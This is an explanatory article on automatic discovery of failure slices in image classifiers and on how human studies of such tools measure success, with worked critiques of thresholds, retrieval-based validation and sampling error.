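# Can practitioners use automatically discovered model failures? Human evaluation studies and how to judge them

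## What a failure slice is and what a practitioner has to do with it

Practitioners usually judge a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs such as photographs, by its accuracy, the share of unseen examples it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average, so it can hide a *failure slice*, a subset of the data on which the model makes errors more often than it does overall. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built algorithms that sort a model's errors into candidate failure slices, and interactive tools that help a person hunt for new failures. With either, a person still has to work out what the failing examples have in common, check that the answer is true, and decide what to do about it. Researchers have built new tools much more often than they have studied whether people can do this.

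### How a good average hides a bad group

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used a model that detects tennis rackets to introduce the problem to their study participants. Its accuracy was 86.6% on photos of rackets with people in them and 41.2% on photos of rackets without people. If, hypothetically, nine in ten racket photos included a person, accuracy over all of them would be about 82%, which looks respectable and hides the model's poor performance on photos without people. If only one photo in a hundred lacked a person, the average would be about 86%, and the failure would be practically invisible.

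Johnson and colleagues measure the size of such a failure by its *performance gap*, which is the model's accuracy on the whole class minus its accuracy on the described group. With the invented nine-to-one mix, the gap for rackets without people is about 41 percentage points. A claim that the model underperforms on some group counts as correct when the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, τ. There is no natural value for τ. Johnson and colleagues mostly use 20 points, while *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses 10 and compares a group with everything outside it.

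Johnson and colleagues don't say why a racket detector would need people in the photo, but a likely cause is a *spurious correlation*, an association in the training data between the label and some feature that isn't part of what the label means. If most training photos of rackets show someone holding one, a model can score well by using the person as a cue, and it will then do badly when the cue is absent.

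Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, produced a failure like this on purpose. They took a collection of celebrity portraits and picked 30,000 of them so that wearing eyeglasses correlated strongly (0.8) with wearing a necktie. Then they trained a model to detect neckties. Among all the people without a necktie, the model gave the right answer 99.1% of the time. Among those who also wore glasses, it gave the right answer 51.9% of the time. (The code printed with the example seems to count wrong answers for the second figure, in which case the true rate is 48.1%. It's a coin toss either way.)

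The same thing happens without anyone arranging it. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but came to rely on the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Those models often miss a collapsed lung when the X-ray shows no drain. Patients without a drain may not have been treated yet, so the models fail where a correct answer matters most.

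Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failure slices and found two common causes besides spurious correlation. Some slices are rare in the training data, such as photos taken at night, and others have an unusually high rate of wrong training labels.

### How slice discovery works

If every photo were tagged for "person present", a practitioner could find the racket problem with one query, but such tags usually don't exist because nobody knew in advance which ones would matter. The obvious alternative is to look through the errors. In their tutorial, Eyuboglu and colleagues test how well a standard image classifier recognises cars in 50,000 photos and print all 155 of its mistakes for the reader. Any pattern is hard to see, and some of the images counted as mistakes do show cars, which the dataset's labels miss.

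A *slice discovery algorithm* does the sorting without anyone specifying which groups to look for. It takes a trained model and a set of labelled examples, preferably ones the model did not train on. First, it embeds each example, turning it into a list of numbers so that similar examples get similar lists. Then it clusters the embeddings, taking the model's errors into account so that failures of the same kind tend to end up in the same cluster. Finally, it ranks the clusters and returns the worst. The human studies in the following sections rely heavily on two algorithms from 2022, Domino and PlaneSpot, which make different choices at each of these steps.

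Domino takes its embedding from outside the model under test. For photographs it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images paired with text, which places a picture close to a description of it. Domino then fits a Gaussian mixture model. This is a standard clustering method that treats the data as a number of overlapping clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. A plain mixture model would group photos by content alone. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' version each cluster also has its own distribution of true labels and its own distribution of model predictions, and an example fits a cluster in proportion to

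P(embedding | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(prediction | cluster)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the errors count. At zero, only the content of the image matters. As γ rises, each cluster becomes purer in error type (all missed cars, say), but its images may become less alike in content. Domino ranks the clusters by how far their predictions are from the true labels. Because CLIP handles text as well as images, Domino can also propose a caption for each slice. It subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the slice and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the difference.

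PlaneSpot, described in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), instead uses the activations of the tested model's last hidden layer as its embedding. It reduces them to two dimensions with a technique called scvis, then adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a small weight, as a third dimension. This separates photos that got low confidence from similar photos that the model classified correctly. A Gaussian mixture model then clusters the points. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours large groups. A cluster of 200 photos with 60 errors scores 18, while a cluster of 20 photos with 10 errors scores only 5, although its error rate is higher.

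The choice of embedding affects how much access to the model a practitioner needs and which inputs count as similar. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so it works on a model that a practitioner can reach only through an online interface, whereas PlaneSpot needs the model's internals. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP with the tested model's own activations, the slices matched the known failing groups less well, by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for spurious correlations, which makes sense because a model that relies on eyeglasses, for example, has to represent them somewhere.

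Neither algorithm guarantees *coherence*, the degree to which a slice's examples share one concept that a person can name. On the car classifier, Domino returned recognisable groups such as car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, but also one group whose photos seem to have nothing in common.

Slice discovery runs once, over data that the practitioner already holds. An *adaptive testing tool* works in rounds, proposing new test inputs based on the failures a user has already confirmed. In AdaTest, a language model writes the new tests, and the user checks them and files them under *topics*, which are named groups of tests that share a concept and an expected behaviour. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) later extended AdaTest, and AdaVision applies the same idea to images. The user steers the search and can reach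 inputs that no existing dataset contains, but a failure may stay hidden if nobody thinks to look near it. Slice discovery doesn't require anyone to guess in advance where the failures are.

### From a slice to a decision

A slice is a set of photographs. To improve the model with it, a practitioner has to inspect the examples, form a hypothesis about what unites them, validate the hypothesis, and act on it. Johnson and colleagues illustrate these steps with a company about to put a new object detector into a self-driving car.

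The company runs a slice discovery algorithm on dash-cam photos from its field tests, and someone looks through the resulting groups. They notice a lot of white in one group and write down a *hypothesis*, which is a description in words of a group on which they believe the model underperforms. Here, the hypothesis is that the model misses stop signs in snow. The company needs a description because a driver told only to photograph more of "slice 7" wouldn't know what to look for. The description also has to be specific enough for someone else to use it to sort new photos. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues rejected "small tennis rackets" as too vague and suggested rackets designed for children instead.

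Validation means finding more photos of stop signs in snow than the handful in the slice, and measuring whether the model does worse on them than on stop signs in general. If it does, the company can gather more data in snowy regions or delay the launch there.

Suppose the company skips validation, and the model actually detects snowy stop signs as well as any others. The company pays for a winter of unnecessary field testing, or keeps the car out of places where it would have worked. Retraining on the extra snow photos may even make the model worse on other groups, as Johnson and colleagues warn. And the model still has whatever problem caused the misses in that pile of photos, perhaps with distance or dusk, while everyone involved believes they have fixed it.

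Even when a hypothesis is true, the practitioner still has to decide what to do about it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a classifier that struggles with car interiors and racing cars. A maker of self-driving cars may not care about the interiors, while a broadcaster that covers Formula 1 would care a great deal about the racing cars.

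### The stages of making sense of a model

Research on how analysts think describes similar steps. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *sensemaking* for how data scientists gradually build a mental picture of a model from scattered evidence. Its framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. The researchers used the framework to design an analysis tool, then watched 10 data scientists use the tool to choose an image-captioning model. They report that the workflow matched how the participants were already thinking.

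Rastogi and colleagues applied the framework to people testing language models. In the surprise stage, the person sees an output they didn't expect. One participant noticed that a question-answering bot had merely restated the question as its answer. In the schema stage, the person organises such cases, as this participant did by opening a new folder and looking for more of them. In the hypothesis stage, the person generalises beyond the cases they have seen. One expert saw a model rate a sentence as positive when it described a friend's wedding to which the speaker wasn't invited, and guessed that the model would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

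Accounts of the assessment stage differ. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes it as assessing the hypotheses, which would make it the validation step. Rastogi and colleagues treat it as a judgement about the model's overall impact, leave it out of their analysis, and place hypothesis testing in the previous stage. Either way, the hypotheses need testing. Two participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study, convinced that the bot could not do simple arithmetic, didn't save the tests that the bot passed.

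A slice discovery algorithm takes over much of the first two of these stages. It picks out the surprising cases and proposes how to group them, so the user starts from the algorithm's schema rather than their own. The user still has to form a hypothesis and check it.

### What automatic scores leave out

Developers have mostly evaluated slice discovery algorithms without users. The simplest scores are a slice's size and error rate, but neither measures whether a person can understand the slice. For example, a random set of the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but no common theme.

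A slice's error rate can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm built to return errors may return only the other 10%. That slice is coherent and has a 100% error rate, so a reader would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people, when it is right on most of them.

A more careful approach is to plant a failure, or use one that annotators have already labelled, and see whether the algorithm recovers it. Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 such test cases. Domino recovered 36% of the slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. This tests the algorithm, but only on failures that somebody has already named. On real photographs, an algorithm gets no credit for finding a genuine failure outside the annotations, and no one can count the false alarms without a complete list of the model's failures.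 More importantly, the score only compares one set of images with another, so an algorithm can succeed before any person has looked at the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled user studies to future work.

The difference can change which tool looks better. In Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, PlaneSpot found more of the planted failures than Domino, 88% against 64% on synthetic images and 48% against 38% on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. But when Johnson and colleagues showed people both algorithms' slices of COCO photographs, Domino's more often led to a correct hypothesis, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

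## Choosing what to measure: description, satisfaction or correct belief

A benchmark of planted failures involves no users, so anyone who wants to know whether a tool helps people has to choose some other measure of success. Researchers have used at least six. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The researchers describe their own tool's slices. If they can, somebody who knows the tool well can see a pattern in them.
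2. Users describe the slices. If they can, the pattern is visible to people who didn't build the tool.
3. Users rate the slices as easy to describe, or the tool as useful. High ratings mean that people like the tool and may be willing to use it.
4. Users say what they would do about the failures. If they have plans, the output gives them ideas for a next step.
5. Researchers check users' hypotheses on further data. If the hypotheses hold, users have learned something true about the model.
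6. Someone repairs the model on the strength of a hypothesis. If the repair works, the finding was probably good enough to act on.

People can do well on the first four while believing something completely false about the model. Johnson and colleagues point out that relatively few studies measure the fifth.

### Researchers reading their own slices

Papers that introduce a slice discovery algorithm often show a few example slices with descriptions written by the researchers. According to Johnson and colleagues, these researchers typically look at the top three, five or ten images in a slice, and most never check that the model does badly on the group they describe. In 2021, d'Eon and colleagues argued that their method beat a competitor's because the images in the competitor's slices seemed to have little in common.

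Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), is a good example of how much such a reading leaves open. It trains a small decision tree to predict which photos the tested model will get wrong, rather than clustering images. The tree's inputs are the numerical features that a second image model computes for each photo. Each path through the tree is a candidate failure slice, such as "purses for which feature 1456 is below 0.3641". People can't act on a description like that, so Barlow also illustrates each feature with the photos in which it is strongest, heatmaps of the regions that activate it, and copies of the photos altered to make it stronger still.

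Singla and colleagues concluded from the pictures for feature 1456 that it detects buckles. A standard classifier from that period failed on 31% of the purses in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos, and on 42% of the purses for which this feature was weak. The researchers then looked at a random sample of those failures and saw no buckles.

The error rates were measured for a range of values of feature 1456. The researchers linked that range to buckles only by eye, and they looked only at failures. If the purses that the model recognised mostly lack visible buckles too, buckles matter less than the failures suggest. To find out, someone would have to sort purses by whether they have a buckle and compare the error rates. Even if the name is exactly right, the 11-point performance gap counts as a failure at a threshold of 10 points but not at 20.

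### Asking other people to describe them

Besides interpreting the features themselves, Singla and colleagues recruited 312 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers gave 5,971 answers on 1,200 feature visualisations, nearly always five for each. They described the feature in up to three words and again in up to fifteen, rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were, and picked the most useful of the three views.

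The average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 for more than 800 of the features. Workers found the heatmap the most useful view in 43% of answers, the altered photos in 18%, and the two together in 32%. They found no view useful in 7% of answers, and "none" won the majority vote for fewer than 1% of features. Singla and colleagues take these results as evidence that their method explains a large number of features.

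This is evidence that people can write a description and feel fairly good about it, but it doesn't show whether their descriptions agree. Singla and colleagues provide some data on agreement in an appendix. They converted each description into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 for a perfect match. They print results for five features that workers found easy to describe and five that workers found difficult. For the longer descriptions, the average similarity works out at 0.42 in both groups. The short descriptions of one "easy" feature, from the scuba diver class, were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

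In these ten examples, which are few and may not be typical, a high ease rating did not indicate whether people saw the same pattern. The study also had no correct answers to check against, because nobody knows independently what a feature detects. Even perfect agreement would therefore not have shown that the workers were right.

The participants in Singla and colleagues' second study were much closer to the intended audience. They were 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft with experience of vision tasks. Five were machine learning engineers, and the rest were researchers, data scientists and applied scientists. In a one-hour session, each imagined being on a team about to deploy an image classifier and looked at Barlow's output for two groupings. A grouping is either all the photos of one class or all the photos the model assigned to that class. Participants saw a small decision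 tree with the error rate at each node, photos from the node, and the pictures of the feature responsible for the split.

All 14 participants could describe the features of at least one grouping, and 10 could describe both. The other four saw features that seemed to stand for two things at once, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how a feature's strength related to the images. They wanted more than five example images.

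"At least one" is an easy standard to meet here, because Singla and colleagues had preselected the first grouping from five whose features the crowd workers found easy to describe. That was a sensible way to teach people the tool, but results on that grouping are weak evidence of how the tool performs on an ordinary class. The second grouping was chosen at random, so it provides better evidence. Ten of the 14 people described both groupings and the other four described one, so between 10 and 14 people could describe the random grouping.

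Nobody checked whether the descriptions were true. Participants then judged whether each feature was a spurious correlation, and one said that a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector, which the model shouldn't be using. That judgment is reasonable only if the feature does detect hair, rather than something that tends to appear near it, such as a headrest. The study also had no baseline condition, so it can't show whether these practitioners would have described the failures just as well after an hour with only the misclassified photos.

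### Ease and satisfaction

Ratings are easy to collect and useful, because people won't use a tool they dislike, even if it is accurate. But they are a poor guide to what people have learned. In the comparison by Johnson and colleagues, participants found the slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot significantly easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses.

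Recent tools for language models supply the description themselves, which changes what there is to rate. CLEAR (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, the judge, to write a short critique of each of the tested model's answers. It then groups the critiques into named issues and counts them. For example, it reported calculation errors in 13% of one model's answers to a set of school maths problems. The user no longer has to work out what the failures have in common, but still has to decide whether to believe the list.

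Yehudai and colleagues surveyed 12 AI practitioners and researchers, mostly application developers, who explored CLEAR's results on three datasets. The survey's three sections covered how useful the tool was for understanding errors, saving time and making debugging decisions; how it compared with participants' current practice; and how far they trusted it. At the time, 75% of participants inspected errors by hand.

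On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave average scores of 4.33 for the potential to catch issues they would have overlooked, 4.25 for both saving time and being better than existing practice, and 4.16 for finding common failures at scale. Trustworthiness got the lowest score, 3.83. Yehudai and colleagues also report that 74% would act on the output or consider it, which presumably means nine of the twelve. Some participants found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were critical.

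The participants had good reason to be less sure about trust. Yehudai and colleagues ran CLEAR twice on one model's answers to a set of technical support questions, using the same judge but changing the prompt. CLEAR found no issues in 52% of the answers with a general prompt, but in only 18.5% with a prompt written for the task. A developer would think the model gets half the questions right if they believed the first figure, but that it is nearly useless if they believed the second. A participant could have given the tool 4.25 for saving time after seeing either figure.

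*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar survey for a tool that flags software package names invented by coding models. The respondents, 24 computer science undergraduates, rated it 4.42 out of 5 overall and 4.21 for accuracy, and 21 of them said they would use it. They were friends of the intern who ran the survey, and *Names Can Hurt* warns that social pressure may have influenced their answers. It treats the results as a sign that people like the tool, not as proof that they will use it. There is also little reason to ask users to rate accuracy, since it can be measured directly by counting how many of the flagged names are really invented. The survey did lead to one improvement, because a participant's bad experience exposed a fault in the tool and the developers rewrote that part.

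### Plans and the feeling of being able to act

Asking practitioners how they would fix a model's errors seems more practical than asking them for a rating. When Singla and colleagues asked the Microsoft practitioners how they would reduce the errors, the most common answer was to collect more data. Some suggested changing the model's architecture, usually to give it more capacity.

A sensible plan can still rest on a false premise. One participant, looking at tiger cats, proposed to check whether most tiger cats in the training data have a green background and, if so, to add more varied photos. "Green background" is Singla and colleagues' name for the feature that best separates the tiger cats the model gets wrong. In their results, the photos where this feature is weak contain 95.2% of the errors and have an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 77.2% for the whole class, so they make up about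 84% of the class (0.952 × 0.772 / 0.879). If the name is right, most tiger cats in the training data do not have a strongly green background, and the participant's reason for adding photos no longer holds. The participant was wise to propose checking first, but the study counts proposals and records this one as an example of data collection.

A study in *Evalet* (2025) measured both how confident people were that they could act on the issues they found and how well they did at finding them. Evalet is a tool for reviewing a language model's outputs and another model's evaluations of them. It splits each output into fragments and evaluates them separately. Ten participants used both Evalet and a version that gave one overall evaluation per output. With Evalet, they were much more confident that they could resolve the issues they had found (5.10 against 3.00 on a seven-point scale), but they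 found slightly fewer issues in the outputs.

In another exercise, participants tried to correct known faults in the evaluations, and the researchers scored the corrections on separate test items. On advertisements, participants using fragments fixed 77% of the test items, against 73% with the overall evaluations. On horror stories, they fixed 25%, against 38%. With only five people in each combination of task and version, those differences mean very little. The researchers also supplied the faults, so the exercise doesn't directly test the confidence ratings. Still, a two-point rise in confidence would be more impressive if performance had also risen.

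### Right answers and working repairs

Several newer studies do score people's answers, mostly on the behaviour of *coding agents*, language models that write and run code over many steps. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which people understood an agent's run and diagnosed its errors better with an interactive picture of the run than with plain logs. The study measures correct understanding against a baseline, but only for single runs. Someone who understands why an agent failed once may not know whether it often fails that way. A hypothesis about a failure slice is a claim about a whole group of inputs, most of which the user hasn't seen.

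Joshi (2026) measured both accuracy and confidence in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*. Each of 20 participants saw one failed run as a raw log, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a report from Joshi's system. Among the ten developers, accuracy in naming the root cause was 42% with the raw log, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% with the report. Their confidence was 3.2, 4.8 and 6.1 out of 7. Experts rated the developers' proposed fixes lowest with the raw log and highest with the report.

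Here confidence and accuracy do rise together, but the report *states* the root cause and recommends fixes, so participants could simply copy them. The accuracy is therefore partly the system's own, and the system put 26 of 32 failures in the right category. If the report had named the wrong cause, the same people might have been wrong and just as confident. (The paper also needs careful reading. It attributes 44% of the agent's failures to planning in one place and 1 in 32 in another.)

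Researchers can also score a tool's output without studying its users. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, extended CLEAR to agents and compared the issues it found with errors that human annotators had marked. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Averaged over the categories of error, the better of their two judges scored 0.46, against 0.20 for always guessing the four most common categories. When every error counted equally, the scores were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.46. This comparison helps show whether the listed issues are real, which is evidence the original survey lacked, but it doesn't show what a developer would conclude from the list. *TraceSIR* (2026) considers practitioners only in its scoring criteria, where usefulness to a practitioner is one of five equally weighted parts of an error report's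 score.

For failure slices, the corresponding test is to check the user's hypothesis on new examples. The test needs a baseline, because people sometimes guess right from a random set of errors. A hypothesis can also be correct without explaining why the model fails. Suppose the model misses more purses without buckles, but only because most of them are cloth bags and it's bad at recognizing cloth. The hypothesis would pass the test, but collecting a thousand photos of leather purses without buckles wouldn't help. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that Barlow finds correlations and leave causes to future work.

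Measuring whether a repair succeeds would catch that mistake, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. The result can also mislead, because a model may improve simply from getting more training data, even if the hypothesis behind the repair was wrong. A failed repair doesn't show that the hypothesis was wrong, because people may identify a failure correctly without knowing how to fix it.

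### Why ask users anything without testing them?

The best defence of the weaker measures is that researchers often don't yet know what a test should contain. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ANGLER*, studied how people at Apple decide which failures of a translation model to work on. They first interviewed 13 practitioners, then watched seven members of the translation team use Angler, a tool that displays small sets of sentences on which the model may be weak. The researchers wanted to learn what information people need, and they say outright that they did not aim to measure whether Angler works better than another tool.

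In one task, participants had to divide a hypothetical budget of 2,000 sentences, to be checked by professional translators, among the sets. They confirmed that the task was realistic, which makes it appealing as an outcome measure, but most declined to name any numbers. They hadn't had time to examine all the sets, and they wanted to pick out the difficult cases within a set instead of paying for the whole set. They also saw no reason to pay translators for mistakes that a simple script could find, such as a changed number. An initial controlled experiment that scored people on their budgets would therefore have produced very little data.

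Robertson and colleagues also learned that summaries weren't enough. One engineer recalled data whose keywords suggested news articles, but reading it showed that it contained fraudulent messages. Interviews can reveal such problems before a tool exists. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who said they distrusted the summaries agents wrote of their own work, so the researchers built their display from recorded actions.

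This defence doesn't apply to the CLEAR survey, which Yehudai and colleagues present as confirming the tool's effectiveness. Robertson and colleagues mostly claim only what their study can support, though they do conclude that participants formed "more interesting and user-focused hypotheses" when they read sentences as well as statistics. Their study had no comparison group, and most participants couldn't judge the Spanish translations they saw. The researchers propose the missing test, in which people would get a real budget and translators would check whether the sentences those people chose contained failures that nobody knew about.

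## Checking whether a user's hypothesis about the model is true

To score people on whether they have learned something true about a model, researchers need a rule for what counts as true and a set of images to apply it to. The rule is short, but finding the images is hard because the way researchers look for them can change whether a hypothesis is judged true.

### The gap and the threshold

Johnson and colleagues test hypotheses about one class of object at a time. Call the model f, the test photos of that class D, and the photos in D that fit the hypothesis Φ. Each photo x has a true label y. The performance gap is

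Gap(f, Φ) = (1/|D|) Σ over D of 1[f(x) = y] − (1/|Φ|) Σ over Φ of 1[f(x) = y]

The term 1[f(x) = y] equals 1 when the model f is right about a photo and 0 when it is wrong, so each half of the formula is an accuracy. The hypothesis that f underperforms on Φ counts as correct when Gap(f, Φ) exceeds the threshold τ.

Every photo in D contains the object, so the only error the model can make is to miss it. This rule can't test a participant's claim that the model finds giraffes in photos that have none.

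D also includes Φ, so a failing group lowers the average it is compared with. If the group makes up a share s of the class, the gap equals (1 − s) times the difference in accuracy between the rest of the class and the group, so the effect is small for rare groups. In the earlier example, where one racket photo in ten lacked a person, the gap was about 41 points. If six in ten lacked a person, the gap would be only 18 points, and the same statement about the same model would count as incorrect at τ = 0.2.

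Johnson and colleagues introduce the 0.2 threshold as an example and don't derive it. The same four researchers had used a similar cutoff a year earlier, in Plumb and colleagues, where they kept an experiment on photographs only if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the planted group than outside it. Johnson and colleagues also repeated their analysis at seven thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, and the ranking of the tools stayed the same.

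A minimum difference of twenty points is sensible for the model in their study, which found between 58% and 83% of the objects, depending on the class, but it would be far too coarse for a stronger model. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) counted only serious mistakes by a standard ImageNet classifier. The classifier made such mistakes on 0.48% of computer-generated pictures of flies, and on 4.11% when the fly was on a flower. The second rate is nearly nine times the first, but the difference is under four points. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare the error rate for a description with the rate for the class, without requiring a fixed minimum difference in points. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to fixed cut-offs more generally, because error rates vary so much between kinds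 of failure that any single value is hard to defend.

Choosing the threshold τ is partly a decision about which failures are worth fixing. A four-point difference could matter a great deal for stop signs and not at all for a holiday album, so a company should probably set its own τ instead of copying one from a user study.

### From a sentence to a sample of photos

The exact gap requires every photo in Φ. Johnson and colleagues had 180 hypotheses to check and decided that going through a whole class for each would take too long, so they estimated the gap from samples. Plumb and colleagues had already proposed testing users' descriptions on matching images. The full procedure in Johnson and colleagues has six steps:

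1. Turn the hypothesis into a prompt, usually of the form "a photo of a [class] and …". Hypotheses that don't fit this form get their own wording, such as "a greyscale photo of an airplane".
2. Use CLIP to compute how similar the prompt is to every test photo of the class, and rank the photos by that score.
3. Look through the top 80 and keep up to the first 40 that really fit the hypothesis.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on the photos kept.
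5. Measure its accuracy on a reference sample, the 100 photos of the class that are most similar to the plain prompt "a photo of [class]".
6. Subtract the accuracy in step 4 from the accuracy in step 5, and compare the result with τ.

Steps 2 and 3 follow *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which searched billions of web images this way.

Step 3 depends on human judgement, so the researchers wrote a labelling guide. For example, one participant blamed the model's failures on "people feeding a giraffe". To match that description, a photo must show at least one person, and either the person must be holding food or the giraffe must have food in its mouth. Each participant had also marked which of the photos they saw fitted their own description, and the researchers added a criterion to the guide only if it agreed with those marks.

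While labelling, they didn't know which algorithm had prompted a hypothesis or how often the model failed on the photos they were choosing. This matters because many photos are borderline, and a labeller who knew that the model had missed a particular giraffe might be a little more willing to decide that the thing in its mouth was food. Johnson and colleagues don't report how often two people applying the guide would agree, so we don't know how much the labels still depend on individual judgement.

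The researchers excluded a hypothesis if the search found fewer than 15 matching photos, which removed 44 of the 180. Of the remaining 136, 70 (51%) had a gap above 0.2. Because the 44 were not tested, the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 39%, if all of them were false, to 63%, if all were true. They are also unlikely to be a random selection, because descriptions of rare things are the most likely to be excluded, and rarity is a common cause of failure slices.

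The photos also come from the same test set that the slicing algorithms had sorted, and Johnson and colleagues don't mention removing those a participant had already seen. A hypothesis could therefore pass even if it holds only in this test set. Photos from another source would make a stricter test.

### How retrieval changes the answer

It may seem odd to use 100 retrieved photos as the reference when the model's accuracy on the whole class is known. Johnson and colleagues did it because the photos that CLIP ranks highest are not typical of their class:

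| Class | Accuracy on the 100 top-ranked photos | Accuracy on all test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Train | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Giraffe | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Skis | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Broccoli | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The researchers suspect that CLIP gives higher scores to iconic views, in which nothing hides the object. A later paper, *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes this more plausible. Chew and colleagues gave 17 CLIP-type models photos of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture, and had them choose the caption that named both. All 17 did worse when the object was away from the centre. For one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 31.9%. In the models they examined more closely, information about the off-centre object was still present at an intermediate stage but was lost when the model condensed the picture into the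 single embedding that a similarity search uses. A photo with broccoli at the edge of a plate would then rank below one filled with broccoli, and it is probably harder for the tested classifier too.

Skis show the opposite pattern, and Johnson and colleagues don't explain why. One guess is that the photos closest to "a photo of skis" show skis without the skier and slope that help the classifier.

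The choice of reference can determine whether a hypothesis is judged correct. Suppose a participant thinks the model often misses broccoli in soup, and the model finds the broccoli in 60% of the matching photos. The hypothesis is judged correct against the retrieved reference, because 60% is 28 points below the model's rate there, but wrong against the whole class, where 60% is 2 points above the model's rate.

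Comparing one retrieved sample with another is fair only if retrieval makes both easier by the same amount, and there is little reason to expect that. Broccoli in soup won't look iconic, so retrieval might add 30 points to the model's accuracy on broccoli in general but only five on broccoli in soup. A group with no true gap would then appear to have a 25-point gap. Comparing the retrieved soup photos with the whole class instead risks hiding a real gap, because those photos may be easier than most soup photos.

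Johnson and colleagues also tried *contrastive* retrieval, which compares each photo's similarity to the hypothesis with its similarity to the plain class prompt, and puts the photos that fit the hypothesis better at the top. All the candidates for a giraffe hypothesis already contain a giraffe, so the word "giraffe" in the prompt doesn't narrow the search. With ordinary ranking, a search for giraffes with zebras may therefore return photos that are very obviously of giraffes, whether or not they show zebras.

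The comparison of the two rankings used five hypotheses, one for each class: water skis, an airplane with people, broccoli with other food, a giraffe with zebras, and many people standing outside a train. With contrastive retrieval, 75% of the photos fitted the description, against 48% with the default ranking. But the model's accuracy was 35% on the contrastively retrieved photos and 65% on those from the default ranking.

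Some of that difference comes from photos that didn't belong to the group. When the researchers kept only those that did, accuracy was 30% with contrastive retrieval and 47% with the default. Accuracy can therefore differ by 17 points, almost as much as τ, between two hand-checked sets of photos from the same group. Johnson and colleagues think contrastive retrieval may understate the model's accuracy on the group. Researchers would have to label all the matching photos to find out which figure is closer to the true accuracy.

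They then ran the full set of hypotheses through three variants of the procedure, with τ at 0.2 each time:

| Ranking of photos | Reference | Hypotheses tested | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 retrieved photos of the class | 136 | 51% |
| Default | All photos of the class | 136 | 37% |
| Contrastive | All photos of the class | 160 | 68% |

Changing only the reference lowered the share of correct hypotheses by 14 points. Changing the ranking as well raised it by 31 points, perhaps partly because contrastive retrieval found enough photos to test 24 more hypotheses. It would be unwise to quote any of the three figures as the rate at which people are right about a model. The order of the tools is more reliable because it was the same in all three variants.

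### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with perfectly representative photos, 15 is a small number. The following calculation is an illustration with invented accuracies. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the class and on 70% of the group, so there is no true gap, and the researchers draw 100 photos of the class and 15 of the group at random. The standard error of the estimated gap is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 15) ≈ 0.127

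A gap of 0.2 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a gap at least that large occurs by chance about 6% of the time. With 40 matching photos, the standard error falls to 0.086 and the false alarm rate falls to 1%.

If the group's true accuracy is 60%, the gap is real but, at 10 points, too small to count, so the hypothesis should fail. It still passes 23% of the time with 15 photos and 13% of the time with 40. If the true accuracy is 40%, the gap is 30 points and the hypothesis should pass, but it fails at the same rates.

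Chance can't explain the overall result. If none of the 136 hypotheses had described a group with a true gap, and each had only 15 photos, about eight would have passed instead of 70. But a practitioner usually has only one hypothesis, and a single pass with 15 photos and a gap of 22 points is much weaker evidence of a true gap. More photos of the group would strengthen that evidence. Enlarging the reference sample would help little, because it contributes only about an eighth of the variance in the 15-photo case.

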